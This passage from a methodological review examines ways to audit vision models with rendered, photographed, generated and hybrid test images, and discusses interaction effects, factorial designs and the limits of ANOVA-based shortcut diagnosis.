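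An auditor who knew $p$ could reweight the results, but nobody knows how often each scene occurs. It is safer to use such averages to compare factors than to estimate an error rate, but even the comparison can mislead. Light was the hardest factor for every model in PUG: ImageNet. The dataset's description calls this factor light intensity, yet the seven settings it lists are colours: white, blue, green, red, cyan, magenta and yellow. The researchers also varied the light in an opera house, while they varied size, texture and camera angle on an empty salt flat. The low scores for light therefore come from objects under mostly coloured lamps in a more elaborate scene, and are weak evidence of how these models perform at dusk or in a dim kitchen.

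Rendered images can also mislead by showing objects in poses they rarely take. ResNet-50 was right 38.0% of the time when objects were turned about the vertical axis, but only 23.6% when they were pitched and 22.9% when they were rolled. The pitch and roll angles included fully upside down. Such poses are more realistic for some objects than for others, since a cup often lies on its side but a piano hardly ever does.

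Strange scenes, such as a cow on a beach, separate cues that usually occur together. A failure on such a scene can reveal a cue even if the scene is too rare to affect accuracy, but only if the model uses the same cues in strange scenes as in ordinary ones. A model might rely on shape to recognise sharks in ordinary scenes and use texture only when nothing else in the picture makes sense. An auditor would then identify a cue that the model rarely uses. Auditors can reduce this risk by starting from an ordinary scene and changing one thing at a time, as Alcorn and colleagues did when they rotated objects away from poses the model had recognised.

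### Traces of the change

The method an auditor uses to change an image can also leave artifacts, and a model might respond to those. Esfahani and colleagues built their benchmark partly to measure this. The task is to decide whether an image breaks the physics of the scene, name the violation, draw a box around the affected region and explain the fault.

They used the renderer Mitsuba 3 to create 500 scene families, each with one clean image and ten images with a different violation in each. Four violations concern shadows: one that points the wrong way, one that doesn't match the light on the object, a missing cast shadow, and a missing contact shadow (the dark line where an object meets the floor). Three concern reflections: one that is missing, one at the wrong angle, and one of the wrong object. The other three are a misplaced highlight, a floating object, and an object that hides something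 in front of it.

The researchers create some violations by changing the scene before rendering it, for example by lifting an object off the floor. They create others by compositing, which means pasting part of one image into another. To produce a wrong shadow, they can render the scene again with the lamp elsewhere and paste only the shadow into the original image. The pasting may leave a faint edge or a change of colour, and a model could learn to detect those traces instead of whether the shadow matches the light.

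The researchers set aside 300 families for training and 50 for choosing the best version of each model. The other 150 form three tests of 550 images each:

- The standard test uses new scenes but the same kinds of object, material and light, and the same construction methods.
- The appearance test uses new shapes, materials and lighting with the same construction methods.
- The construction test keeps the familiar appearance but makes each violation by a method that the model did not see in training. If the training images had shadows from a moved lamp, for example, the test images have transferred ones.

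The researchers matched the size of the affected region and the strength of the change across construction methods, so that no method would stand out merely because it altered more of the picture.

Their main score is macro-F1, which prevents a model from scoring high just by favoring the most common label. For each label, precision $P$ is how often the model is correct when it uses that label, and recall $R$ is the share of images with that label that the model finds. The label's F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. Ten in eleven images are violations, so a program that calls every image a violation is right 90.9% of the time. But its macro-F1 is only 47.6%, because its F1 is 95.2% for "violation" and zero for "clean".

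Without extra training, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1.2% macro-F1 on the eleven labels (ten violations and "clean"). After fine-tuning on the training families, it reached 64.0% on the standard test, and two newer models of similar size reached 66.0% and 67.8%. The researchers ran only LLaVA on the other tests:

| Test | Eleven labels, macro-F1 (%) | Clean or violated, macro-F1 (%) | Box overlap (%) |
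|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.0 | 94.8 | 60.5 |
| New appearance | 52.4 | 86.7 | 50.6 |
| New construction method | 40.8 | 77.9 | 41.7 |

The margin of error for the eleven-label score is at most 2.6 points, so chance doesn't explain these differences. The score drops twice as much with new construction methods as with new appearances, even though the scenes in the construction test look like the training scenes. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model learned something useful about the physical categories but also relied strongly on cues from how the images were made.

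### How far the result reaches

The score for detecting whether anything is wrong at all also fell, by 16.9 points. Confusing similar violations, such as the two kinds of wrong shadow, could lower macro-F1 on the eleven labels, but it can't lower this score.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the construction test's images are harder. One way of making a wrong shadow may be less obvious than another even if both alter the same number of pixels by the same amount. Three human raters scored 82.0% on the eleven labels, but they saw only images from the standard test. If people also dropped to about 60% on the construction test, difficulty would account for most of the model's loss. Training a second copy of LLaVA on the held-out methods and running it on the same 550 images would also test this. If that copy scored about 64%, the images would be no harder, and the first copy's failure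 would come from its training.

An earlier trial run gives some hint about individual violations. LLaVA's F1 was 99.0% for missing contact shadows and zero for impossible occlusion. The researchers list a bright rim or halo as the main shortcut risk for missing contact shadows. They report that the model mistook the impossible-occlusion images for floating objects, but 150 such mistakes would have cut the F1 for floating objects to about 66%, and it was 99.7%. A breakdown of the final results by construction method would show more clearly where traces helped, but the researchers don't include one, although they call such breakdowns central to their claim.

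The models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The researchers trained it on 3,300 images with its visual encoder frozen. A stronger model that could already predict how shadows fall might benefit less from the traces.

Fine-tuning also limits the result. LLaVA could learn that a halo indicates a missing contact shadow because it was trained three times on each of up to 300 images that paired the two. Leclerc and colleagues never trained their ImageNet classifier on renders, so it couldn't learn what a trace from their software predicts. Traces could still distract such a model, but they couldn't systematically lead it to the right answer. The experiment by Esfahani and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against trusting a high score from a model trained and tested on images from one pipeline, but much weaker evidence against audits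 of models that were never trained on the pipeline's images.

### What auditors can do about it

Leclerc and colleagues argue for changing the scene before rendering, which avoids pasted edges. This works for pose, background, light and most other factors in an ordinary audit. It doesn't work for every physical violation, because a physically based renderer computes the correct shadow for whatever scene it receives. To get a wrong shadow, the auditor has to override the renderer or edit its output. Some software can switch off a single object's shadow without leaving a cut edge, but a shadow that points the wrong way usually requires compositing.

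When compositing is necessary, the auditor can subtract the clean image from the altered one to find halos and stray colour changes, which appear as differences outside the intended region. Esfahani and colleagues do this and also automatically check for large changes along pasted boundaries. Subtraction is less useful when the auditor moves a lamp, because every surface in the scene may then legitimately change.

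Difference images can also reveal when a change left the picture unaltered. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, the scores seemed least sensitive to the background, with shifts of about 10%. But the new background was placed behind the finished scene, and 13% of the overhead views stayed byte-for-byte identical, which makes a model look robust to the background even if it isn't.

A placebo edit would test directly for traces left by editing. The auditor cuts out the correct shadow, pastes it back in the same place with the same software, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the pasting caused it. An auditor can also make the same change by two methods and trust the result only if both have the same effect. This applies the idea of the construction test to models that have not been fine-tuned.

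The same approach extends to whole renderers. *ENACT* (2025), which tests how well vision-language models follow a robot's actions, has a design auditors could copy. It shows the same scenes in four versions: with path tracing, with standard ray tracing, with reflections and several other lighting effects switched off, and restyled as photographs by an image generator. A result that appears in all four versions is unlikely to come from one renderer's quirks.

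Sorokin and colleagues made agreement between simulators part of their search for failures by running each road in two simulators at once. On average, 70% of the failures they found this way recurred in a third simulator, compared with 47% after a search in one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) had already found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin (a detailed simulation of that particular car) better than either alone. Agreement is stronger evidence when the simulators have little in common, but two of the three that Sorokin and colleagues used run on the same game engine, Unity, and could share its flaws.

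## The case for edited photographs and learned image generators

Two renderers can give matching results that still differ from a camera's, so some researchers want test images to stay close to real photographs. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, object that rendered images often don't look photorealistic and that an auditor may need a 3D scan of every object. Auditors can instead take new photographs for the test, use a learned generator, or combine a generator with a simulator. A learned generator produces images or video from patterns in its training data, without an explicit scene description. All three options give the auditor less control than a renderer does.

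### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a short list, and a phone app assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. The app showed a box turning into the required position, then drew it over the camera image so the worker could line up the object. The test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

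Because the app chose the room at random, the room no longer depended on the object. ObjectNet therefore approximates an intervention, but it doesn't provide counterfactual pairs, since no worker had to photograph the same object in two rooms. Changing the room also changes the light, surfaces and clutter.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks released between 2012 and 2018 on ObjectNet. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs, while people recognised the objects in about 95% of the ObjectNet pictures. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) pointed out that many ObjectNet photographs show several objects. When he gave the networks only the target object, he recovered only around 10–15% of the reported loss.

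The cause of the drop is less clear. ResNet-152's accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst, and the gaps for viewpoint and rotation were about 15 and 20 points. Barbu and colleagues concluded that these factors explain much of the loss. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, so chance differences also add to the gap. Each class has about 40 photographs per room, and the network classified only 29% of all photographs correctly. At that sample size and accuracy, the gap between the best and worst of four rooms would be more than 10 points even if the room had no effect.

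Newer models have closed the gap. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, scores 88.2% on the 113 shared classes and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. On all 313 classes it scores 79.0%, while the rival InternVL-C falls from 80.6% on the shared classes to 67.2%. The paper argues that the usual 113-class subset rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes in particular. Some of the fall probably also comes from choosing among nearly three times as many labels.

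The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded about 48% of them. Nearly a quarter were photographs of screens, taken by people who didn't own the object. At roughly a minute and a half per picture and ten dollars an hour, wages came to about $24,000, or 48 cents per usable photograph. The method is also limited to things people can safely move around at home, which excludes beds, plants and wild animals such as polar bears.

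### Cutting objects out and pasting them elsewhere

An auditor can produce more combinations of objects and backgrounds by editing existing photographs. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a learned inpainting model, and pasted other objects into the 1,137 resulting backgrounds. They tested how accuracy changes as the pasted object becomes less like the one that belonged in the scene.

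To measure likeness, they used the last layer of ten existing classifiers. This layer holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar weights. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged over the ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as this distance grew, with a total drop of 9 to 19 points.

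Every picture in the comparison contains a pasted object, so traces of pasting alone don't explain why accuracy depends on which object it is. Bersch and colleagues warn against comparing the pasted pictures with the original photographs, because resizing and pasting may reduce accuracy too. The decline in accuracy persisted after they accounted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for visible breaks along its edge. This is good evidence that backgrounds affect recognition. However, the result depends on how they measured distance. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings produced a differently shaped curve, so the result concerns visual likeness and not unusual combinations in general.

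### Asking a generator for the change

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from captioned images. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. An auditor could prompt the model for "a photo of a plate in the grass". When Vendrow and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised the plate in only 2% of the images.

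Grass was not the main cause. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the plates Stable Diffusion generated were empty, so the prompt had changed both the background and whether the plates held food.

Vendrow and colleagues therefore used a technique called Textual Inversion to teach the diffusion model a new word for each ImageNet class. Inside the model, each word of a prompt is a vector. The researchers froze the model and adjusted only the vector $v$ for the new word, until it described ImageNet's photographs of that class as well as possible:

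$$v_c = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, v)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is a photograph of class $c$ with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. The model can separate the picture from the noise more accurately when the new word fits the photographs better. Prompts can combine the new word with ordinary ones, as in "a photo of a [new word] in the grass".

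When the prompt used the learned word, the generated plates had food on them. The classifier's accuracy was 90% without grass, 75% with grass and 6% for empty plates. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that the lack of food caused the low accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues found that coffee was a similar cue for mugs, but the plate experiment did not require a 3D model of a plate or a rendering control for food.

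Generators make mistakes, so the researchers used CLIP to score each image against two captions, one naming the object and the other naming the change. They discarded poor matches. On the object caption, an image had to score higher than the lowest-scoring fifth of real ImageNet photographs of that class. The share that passed was 80.3% for "in the grass", 48.3% for "in the rain" and 29.9% for pictures that also had to include a person. Crowd workers found the requested object and change in these images more often than in pictures from the search engine Bing.

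The CLIP filter may reject the pictures that other models would also find hard, which would make the test easier. It also checks only what the captions mention. An empty plate still matches a caption that mentions a plate, so the filter could easily pass the images that produced the misleading 2%.

### Editing one photograph at a time

The plates on grass are new pictures, not altered copies of the plates without it. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a particular photograph, so each edited image can be compared with its original. One model writes a caption for the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image (from a photo to a painting, for example). The software then works backwards from the photograph to a noise pattern from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce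 it, and generates a new image from that noise with the new caption. To keep the layout, it reuses a record of which words affected which parts of the picture in the run with the original caption.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 ImageNet classes that models are known to recognise partly from context. As a control, they ran the photographs through the generator without changing the caption. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly.

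| Model | Original photographs | Reproduced, no edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

The middle column shows that passing a photograph through the generator without editing it does almost no harm. The edits could still do damage, since they change the picture much more than reproducing it does.

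Some edited images may also have the wrong label. Fifteen people examined a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% are mislabelled, that could account for up to 5 points of lost accuracy, and the models lost only 4 to 8. The average losses are therefore weak evidence that the models rely on irrelevant cues. Patterns within a class are more useful. For example, ResNet-50 often stopped recognising a dog sled when the edit changed the dogs' breed. An auditor could check this with photographs of other breeds pulling sleds.

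### Changes nobody asked for

An edit can change attributes that its instruction didn't specify. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. The generator had learned these associations from its training images, just as a classifier learns to associate cows with grass. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a single edit by an older method changed a face's hair colour, gender and makeup together because those attributes were correlated. Auditors can test statistically for such links, but only among attributes they have thought to measure.

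The wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers behind *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that swapping a word for its synonym could determine whether an edit worked at all. (Setting the generator's internal state directly avoids the wording problem, but someone has to find out what each part of that state controls.)

Sometimes the edit changes the correct answer. One of the LANCE classes is "space bar", and an edit that replaced a typewriter with a stapler also removed the space bar. The opposite problem arises when the auditor wants the answer to change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image editor to create animals with unusual numbers of legs, among other things, and reports that it was hard to get unambiguous pictures.

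Defenders of edited images reply that auditors can catch most of these faults with masks, filters and human checks. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, needed particularly strict limits because they test models that outline every object in a picture, and an edit that moves an object's edge makes the stored outline wrong. They call unwanted changes "edits leakage" and reduce it by guiding the diffusion model with a mask of the object. They then discard poor images and use another outlining model to exclude suspect regions from the score, though this may also exclude regions that are correct but hard. Among the 13 models they tested, those trained on massive datasets to recognise any named object were no more robust than conventional models to changes in size and position.

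In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) quantify how far an edit may spread. They ask a vision-language model a question about a picture, have it explain its answer, edit the evidence it cites, and ask again. In one case, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as evidence. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

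Before scoring, their software outlines the target and compares the two pictures. More than 10% of the pixels inside the outline must have changed, and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The software retries a failed edit once, and the researchers drop it if it fails again. These limits are loose enough that in a million-pixel picture whose target fills a tenth of the frame, almost 270,000 pixels outside the target could change, nearly three times the target's area. The check also doesn't test whether a change inside the outline is the right one.

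The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded consistently to 60% of the edits. When Ding and colleagues repeated this test with a second image editor, the score changed by only one point. Quirks of a single editor are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the two editors could share a fault. Replacing the language model that picks out the evidence and grades the answers changed the score more, by six to eight points.

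In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers ran a kind of placebo test by telling an image editor to preserve a picture's content. Comparison software still detected changes, in one case on a blue curtain. The in-context learning team regenerated its unedited pictures with the same model that made the edited ones. This controls for the model's general style, but not for flaws that appear only when it makes an edit, such as removing a leg.

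These checks are affordable because the edits cost so little. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), an editing service completed 4,396 of 5,079 edits in about 17 hours for 643 RMB, or roughly two US cents per finished image. An auditor can discard a third of the images and still have plenty left. Human checks are harder to scale, and people are better at noticing a space bar missing from a keyboard than a slight change in lighting.

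### Simulated motion with a learned appearance

Hybrids divide the work between a simulator, which sets where things are and how they move, and a video model, which makes them look real. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to produce training videos for robots. An AI agent starts from a photograph of a real scene, rebuilds the relevant objects in 3D and writes a program for a task, such as putting a can in a tray. A physics simulator then runs the program with the objects in varying positions, producing a plain-looking video and an exact record of the robot's movements.

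An image editor then makes a realistic version of the first frame, taking the layout from the simulator and the appearance from the photograph. The video model continues from that frame, following the motion in the plain video. To train the video model, Wang and colleagues had the agent rebuild real robot recordings in simulation, which gave them 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos of the same events.

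They measured the benefit by training robots on 50 simulated demonstrations per task, using either the plain or the realistic video of the same movements. In 90 trials on a real robot, one control model succeeded 12.2% of the time after training on the plain videos and 46.7% after training on the realistic ones. Another rose from 27.8% to 60.0%. After training on 50 real demonstrations per task, the two models succeeded 48.9% and 62.2% of the time, respectively. Appearance clearly mattered a lot, but the plain videos used simplified objects, so a careful path-traced version might have narrowed the gap.

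Wang and colleagues built this system to train robots and did not use it to audit vision models. Training can tolerate errors that would spoil an audit. In their tests, the video model reproduced the timing of about 95% of events, such as a gripper touching an object, to within half a second. An auditor testing whether a model notices the moment of contact would have wrong labels for the remaining 5% or so. The pictures also drift over long videos and don't always match between cameras.

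Splitting the work between a simulator and a video model also limits which factors an auditor could control. The auditor could move the can in the simulator, using exact coordinates. But Wang and colleagues changed the lighting and background colour through the video model's prompt, which can again cause unrequested changes. Even when only the can moves, the video model might give the table a different grain. An auditor would have to generate both videos from the same random seed and compare the parts that should match.

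### How the methods compare

The costs in this table are for different kinds of output, so they are only rough guides.

| Method | Control | Realism | Label certainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Exact for every factor in the scene description | Varies with the renderer and the 3D objects | High, since labels come from the scene description | Often seconds of computing per image, plus the work of obtaining 3D objects |
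| Controlled photographs | A few broad factors, with no exact pairs in ObjectNet | Real images | High after manual checks | About 48 cents in wages per usable ObjectNet photograph |
| Learned generator | Flexible, but an edit may change other things | Usually close to photographs | Lower; reviewers found the label plausible for 95% of sampled LANCE images | About two cents per edit, plus checking |
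| Hybrid | Exact for simulated layout and motion, looser for appearance | Close to real video | High in the simulator, lower once the video model has redrawn the scene | About 86 cents per 30-second, three-camera demonstration in a batch of 100, after training the video model |

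## Does changing one scene parameter isolate one cause?

Even in a rendered scene, changing one parameter often changes several things in the image at once, and the size of its effect can depend on the values the auditor chose for the other parameters.

### Average effects

Each counterfactual pair gives one difference between two answers. The average effect of a factor is the mean of these differences over many scenes:

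$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q}\big[\,m(a_1,u) - m(a_0,u)\,\big]$$

Here $m(a,u)$ is a score for the model's answer when the factor has the value $a$ and $u$ is the rest of the scene. The score can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, 1 when the model outputs a certain class and 0 otherwise, or the loss, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. As before, $q$ is the mix of scenes that the auditor renders, and an average effect means little unless the auditor reports $q$.

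The measured effect also depends on the choice of score. The grass detector from the first section is right half the time on either ground, so changing the ground has no average effect on its accuracy, but it has the largest possible effect on how often the detector outputs "cow".

Social scientists use the same definitions when they test people for bias. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), which concerns racial discrimination in access to justice, defines each effect for a single unit and then averages it over all units. Its example varies race, gender and income, which gives three main effects (the average effects of single factors), three interactions between two factors and one interaction among all three.

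### When two factors interact

Suppose an auditor swaps an object's texture and its background, and measures these accuracies:

| | Plain background | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Own texture | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Swapped texture | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Swapping the texture causes a loss of 0.30 on a plain background and 0.70 on a cluttered one. The average loss is 0.50 if half the scenes are cluttered, but no scene in the table shows a loss of 0.50. The average would be 0.34 if a tenth of the scenes were cluttered and 0.66 if nine tenths were.

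An auditor who starts from the easiest scene, where accuracy is 0.90, and changes one factor at a time finds a loss of 0.30 for texture and 0.10 for background. Adding these losses gives an expected accuracy of 0.50 when both change. The actual accuracy is 0.10, and the 0.40 difference is the interaction between texture and background. If the auditor started from the cluttered scene instead, the loss for texture would be 0.70. Both texture results are correct, but each applies only to the background used in that test.

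A ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but missed it at that zoom in front of one mountain scene. Leclerc and colleagues averaged over random poses for every combination of zoom and background, so one awkward angle doesn't explain the failure. They picked this example from those combinations, though, so it is weak evidence of how common such interactions between zoom and background are.

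Fei and colleagues provide better evidence on whether two scene changes affect a model independently. They ran the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of 15 pairs of changes to a simulated task. It succeeded in 97.1% of unchanged tasks, 85.75% with a new background, 57.30% with a moved camera and 37.70% with both. Success with both changes was lower than the roughly 46% expected if the two losses added up, and lower than the roughly 51% expected if each change reduced success by the same proportion with or without the other.

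These two expectations can disagree about whether there is an interaction at all. Write $s_{11}$ for the success rate with both changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one, and $s_{00}$ for the rate with neither. The measure that Fei and colleagues use is negative exactly when

$$s_{11}\,s_{00} < s_{10}\,s_{01}$$

which means that a change leaves a smaller share of successes when the other change is also present. All 15 pairs are negative on this measure, 12 of them significantly. By plain subtraction, however, eight of the 15 pairs do better than the two separate losses would predict. The moved camera and a new starting pose for the robot cost 39.8 and 58.0 points separately, which adds up to more than the robot had to lose, so the 19.05% it managed with both counts as better than expected. By the other measure, which predicts 23%, it is worse. An auditor who reports an interaction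 should therefore say which scale it is on. (In the invented example the two scales agree, since the swapped texture leaves two thirds of the successes on a plain background and an eighth on a cluttered one.)

Interactions can also differ from model to model. In a follow-up to the camera tests in *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, the researchers scored 300 scenes from two camera angles, overhead and tilted by 45 degrees, with two captions, one of which called the picture a top-down view. With SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, the top-down caption raised the score by 0.523 points less in the tilted view than in the overhead view. With a version of CLIP, the difference was 0.174. GPT-4o showed no clear interaction, but its margin of error was about three points on a 100-point scale, so the test could have missed a small one.

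Even the figure of 0.523 averages effects that go in opposite directions. In the tilted view, the caption's advantage shrank by 0.7 to 1.6 points for scenes from five of the six generators, but grew by 2.9 points for scenes from the sixth. The sixth generator numbers its camera angles in reverse. The researchers corrected for this, but an error in the correction could produce the same pattern.

Much of this matters less if an auditor only wants to compare two models or two objects. A change that lowers both scores by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, so only the part of the effect that differs between the two can alter the comparison. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* found that this part was small, typically at most 5.33% of the variance in scores when the researchers varied a setting.

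### Testing several factors at once

A full factorial design includes one run for every combination of the chosen values, so it measures every interaction. With $k$ factors at two values each, it takes $2^k$ runs. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of those runs. According to CAVS's *Integrated Computational Materials Engineering (ICME)*, a full design for five two-value factors needs 32 runs, and fractional designs need 16 or 8.

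Running fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. Designers write the two values of each factor as $-1$ and $+1$. They estimate a main effect by subtracting the mean result at $-1$ from the mean result at $+1$, and they estimate the interaction of A and B the same way, using the product $AB$. To fit five factors into eight runs, they can take all eight combinations of A, B and C, then set $D = AB$ and $E = AC$. Because D equals $AB$ in every run, no analysis of the results can separate the effect of D from the interaction of A and B.

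Suppose the auditor in the texture example adds a lamp that has no effect on the model and tries to test all three factors with only four images. The lamp is on the right when the object has its own texture and a plain background, or a swapped texture and a cluttered background. It is on the left in the other two images. Mean accuracy is then 0.50 with the lamp on the right and 0.70 with it on the left, so moving the lamp to the right falsely appears to lower accuracy by 0.20.

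Statisticians grade designs by "resolution". According to the software company SAS, resolution 3 designs do not protect against interactions, resolution 4 designs keep main effects separate from two-factor interactions, and resolution 5 designs also separate those interactions from one another. With four factors, eight runs are enough for resolution 4 if $D = ABC$. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) illustrates this design with a product-stability experiment. With five factors, eight runs give only resolution 3, while sixteen runs with $E = ABCD$ give resolution 5. An auditor who can render an image in seconds has little reason to use only eight runs.

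Analysis of variance (ANOVA) then divides the variation in the results among the factors and gives each factor an F value, which is the variation linked to that factor divided by the variation left unexplained. An F near 1 means the factor explains no more than chance would. *AgroDesign* (2026), which describes software for farm experiments, gives a textbook example in which nitrogen has an F of 433.5, plant spacing 112.5 and their interaction 1.5. Because the interaction is so small, a reader can interpret the effect of nitrogen without considering spacing, whereas the factors in the texture example can't be separated this way.

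In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) applied this kind of division to the internal responses of three early convolutional networks. They rendered 3D models of chairs, cars and other objects in every combination of object and viewpoint, then split the variance of the responses into a part due to the viewpoint, a part due to the individual object (its "style") and a remainder. Viewpoint accounted for a smaller share of the variance in later layers. In AlexNet, its share fell from 26.4% to 15.6% over the last three layers they studied, while the share for style rose from 28.2% to 49.4%.

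The share of the variation that neither factor explained on its own ranged from 31.5% to 52.4%. This share comes from interaction between the two factors, not noise, because the renders covered every combination and the networks always respond the same way to the same image.

### Sarkar's designed experiments

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, turns these statistics into an audit. The auditor renders images according to a factorial plan, runs the model, and computes the loss on each image. For each factor, the auditor sorts the images into $G$ groups by that factor's value and calculates

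$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar\ell_g - \bar\ell)^2/(G-1)}{\sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (\ell_i - \bar\ell_g)^2/(N-G)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $\bar\ell_g$ is the mean of the $n_g$ images in group $g$, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean of all $N$. If performance drops on values that were rare or missing in training, Sarkar's rule labels the factor a "Type I" gap, or coverage failure. Otherwise, a nuisance factor with a significant F is a "Type II" gap, or shortcut. The auditor then makes training images to fix each gap.

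Sarkar wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had applied the design of experiments to synthetic data for vision. Aubry and Russell had done something similar, so the new part is limited to analysing the loss and using the result to choose training images.

To test the procedure, Sarkar trained models on deliberately flawed data. The first model classified squares, ellipses and hearts. In its 30,000 training images, squares were always in the left third, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only five of 40 orientations appeared. The model scored 100% on these images and 49.9% on a balanced test set. A second model outlined objects in small computer-drawn scenes. Only the objects' material varied across its 500 training scenes. The table gives the F values before and after Sarkar tried to correct the models.

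| Model | Factor | In the training data | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Shape (the task itself) | Varied | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Shapes | Orientation | 5 of 40 values | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Shapes | Scale | Varied | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Shapes | Horizontal position | Tied to shape | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Shapes | Vertical position | Varied | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scenes | Background | Always plain | 89.8 | 9.8 |
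| Scenes | Light intensity | Always normal | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Scenes | Occlusion | Never any | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Scenes | Light direction | Always frontal | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Scenes | Camera angle | Always eye level | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Scenes | Material | Varied | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The audit easily detected the missing orientations but did much worse on the planted shortcut. Horizontal position perfectly predicted the correct answer in training, yet its F was 2.1, lower than the 5.8 for scale, which Sarkar had not manipulated.

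If the model looked only at position, it would be right a third of the time everywhere in a balanced test set, because a third of the images at each position contain the shape the model associates with that position. The average loss would not change with position, so F would be about 1 even though position decided every answer. The shortcut exists only as an interaction between shape and position, which a one-factor ANOVA counts as unexplained variation. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may need an ANOVA with several factors. Even an audit of simple shortcuts like this one needs either that or an analysis of the model's answers instead of its loss.

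The F values of 2.1 for scale and 1.5 for vertical position were statistically significant because the audit used 5,000 images. Under Sarkar's rule, both should count as shortcuts unless they failed the coverage test, but the results table gives neither a label. An auditor who didn't know which faults had been planted would have had four possible shortcuts and no good way to rank them.

Sarkar proposes eight runs for the five factors of the shapes task, with $D = AB$ and $E = AC$, but ran the audits on balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images instead, so these experiments also don't test the claim of efficiency. Sarkar describes the eight-run plan as a resolution 4 design that leaves main effects unconfounded. It is the resolution 3 design described above, so it mixes each main effect with at least one interaction between two other factors.

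### Missing coverage or a shortcut

The background has the largest F in the scenes experiment, 89.8. Every training scene had the same plain background, so the model had never seen a complex one. It failed because its training data lacked coverage, as with unfamiliar orientations. Sarkar calls the background a shortcut, but something that never varies can't help a model predict which pixels belong to which object, so it can't be a shortcut in the sense used here.

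A fall in accuracy can come from either cause. As in the swapped-cue test for robots described earlier, a shift towards the answer that the cue suggests is better evidence of a shortcut. Let $c$ be a class that usually accompanied the cue $a_c$ in training, and let $a_0$ be a neutral value of the same factor. On images that contain no object of class $c$, the auditor can measure

$$S = P(y = c \mid do(a_c)) - P(y = c \mid do(a_0))$$

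Suppose sand appeared mostly with camels in the training images, and two models each recognise 95 of 100 cows on grass but only 55 on sand. On sand, the first model answers "camel" for 5 of the cows and the second for 38. On a tiled floor, each answers "camel" for 3. $S$ is 0.02 for the first model and 0.35 for the second, so only the second result gives much reason to suspect that the model uses sand as a cue. The tiled floor is necessary because some models default to one particular answer whenever a picture is unfamiliar.

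Some of the audits described earlier already include evidence of this kind, such as the robots that picked up the alphabet soup when asked for the tomato sauce. Cue-conflict images include the comparison in every picture by giving an object of one class the texture of another. The labels "bucket" and "pill bottle" for mugs of water and milk are more ambiguous. The labels changed in a consistent direction, but nobody had checked whether buckets and pill bottles in the training photographs contain those liquids.

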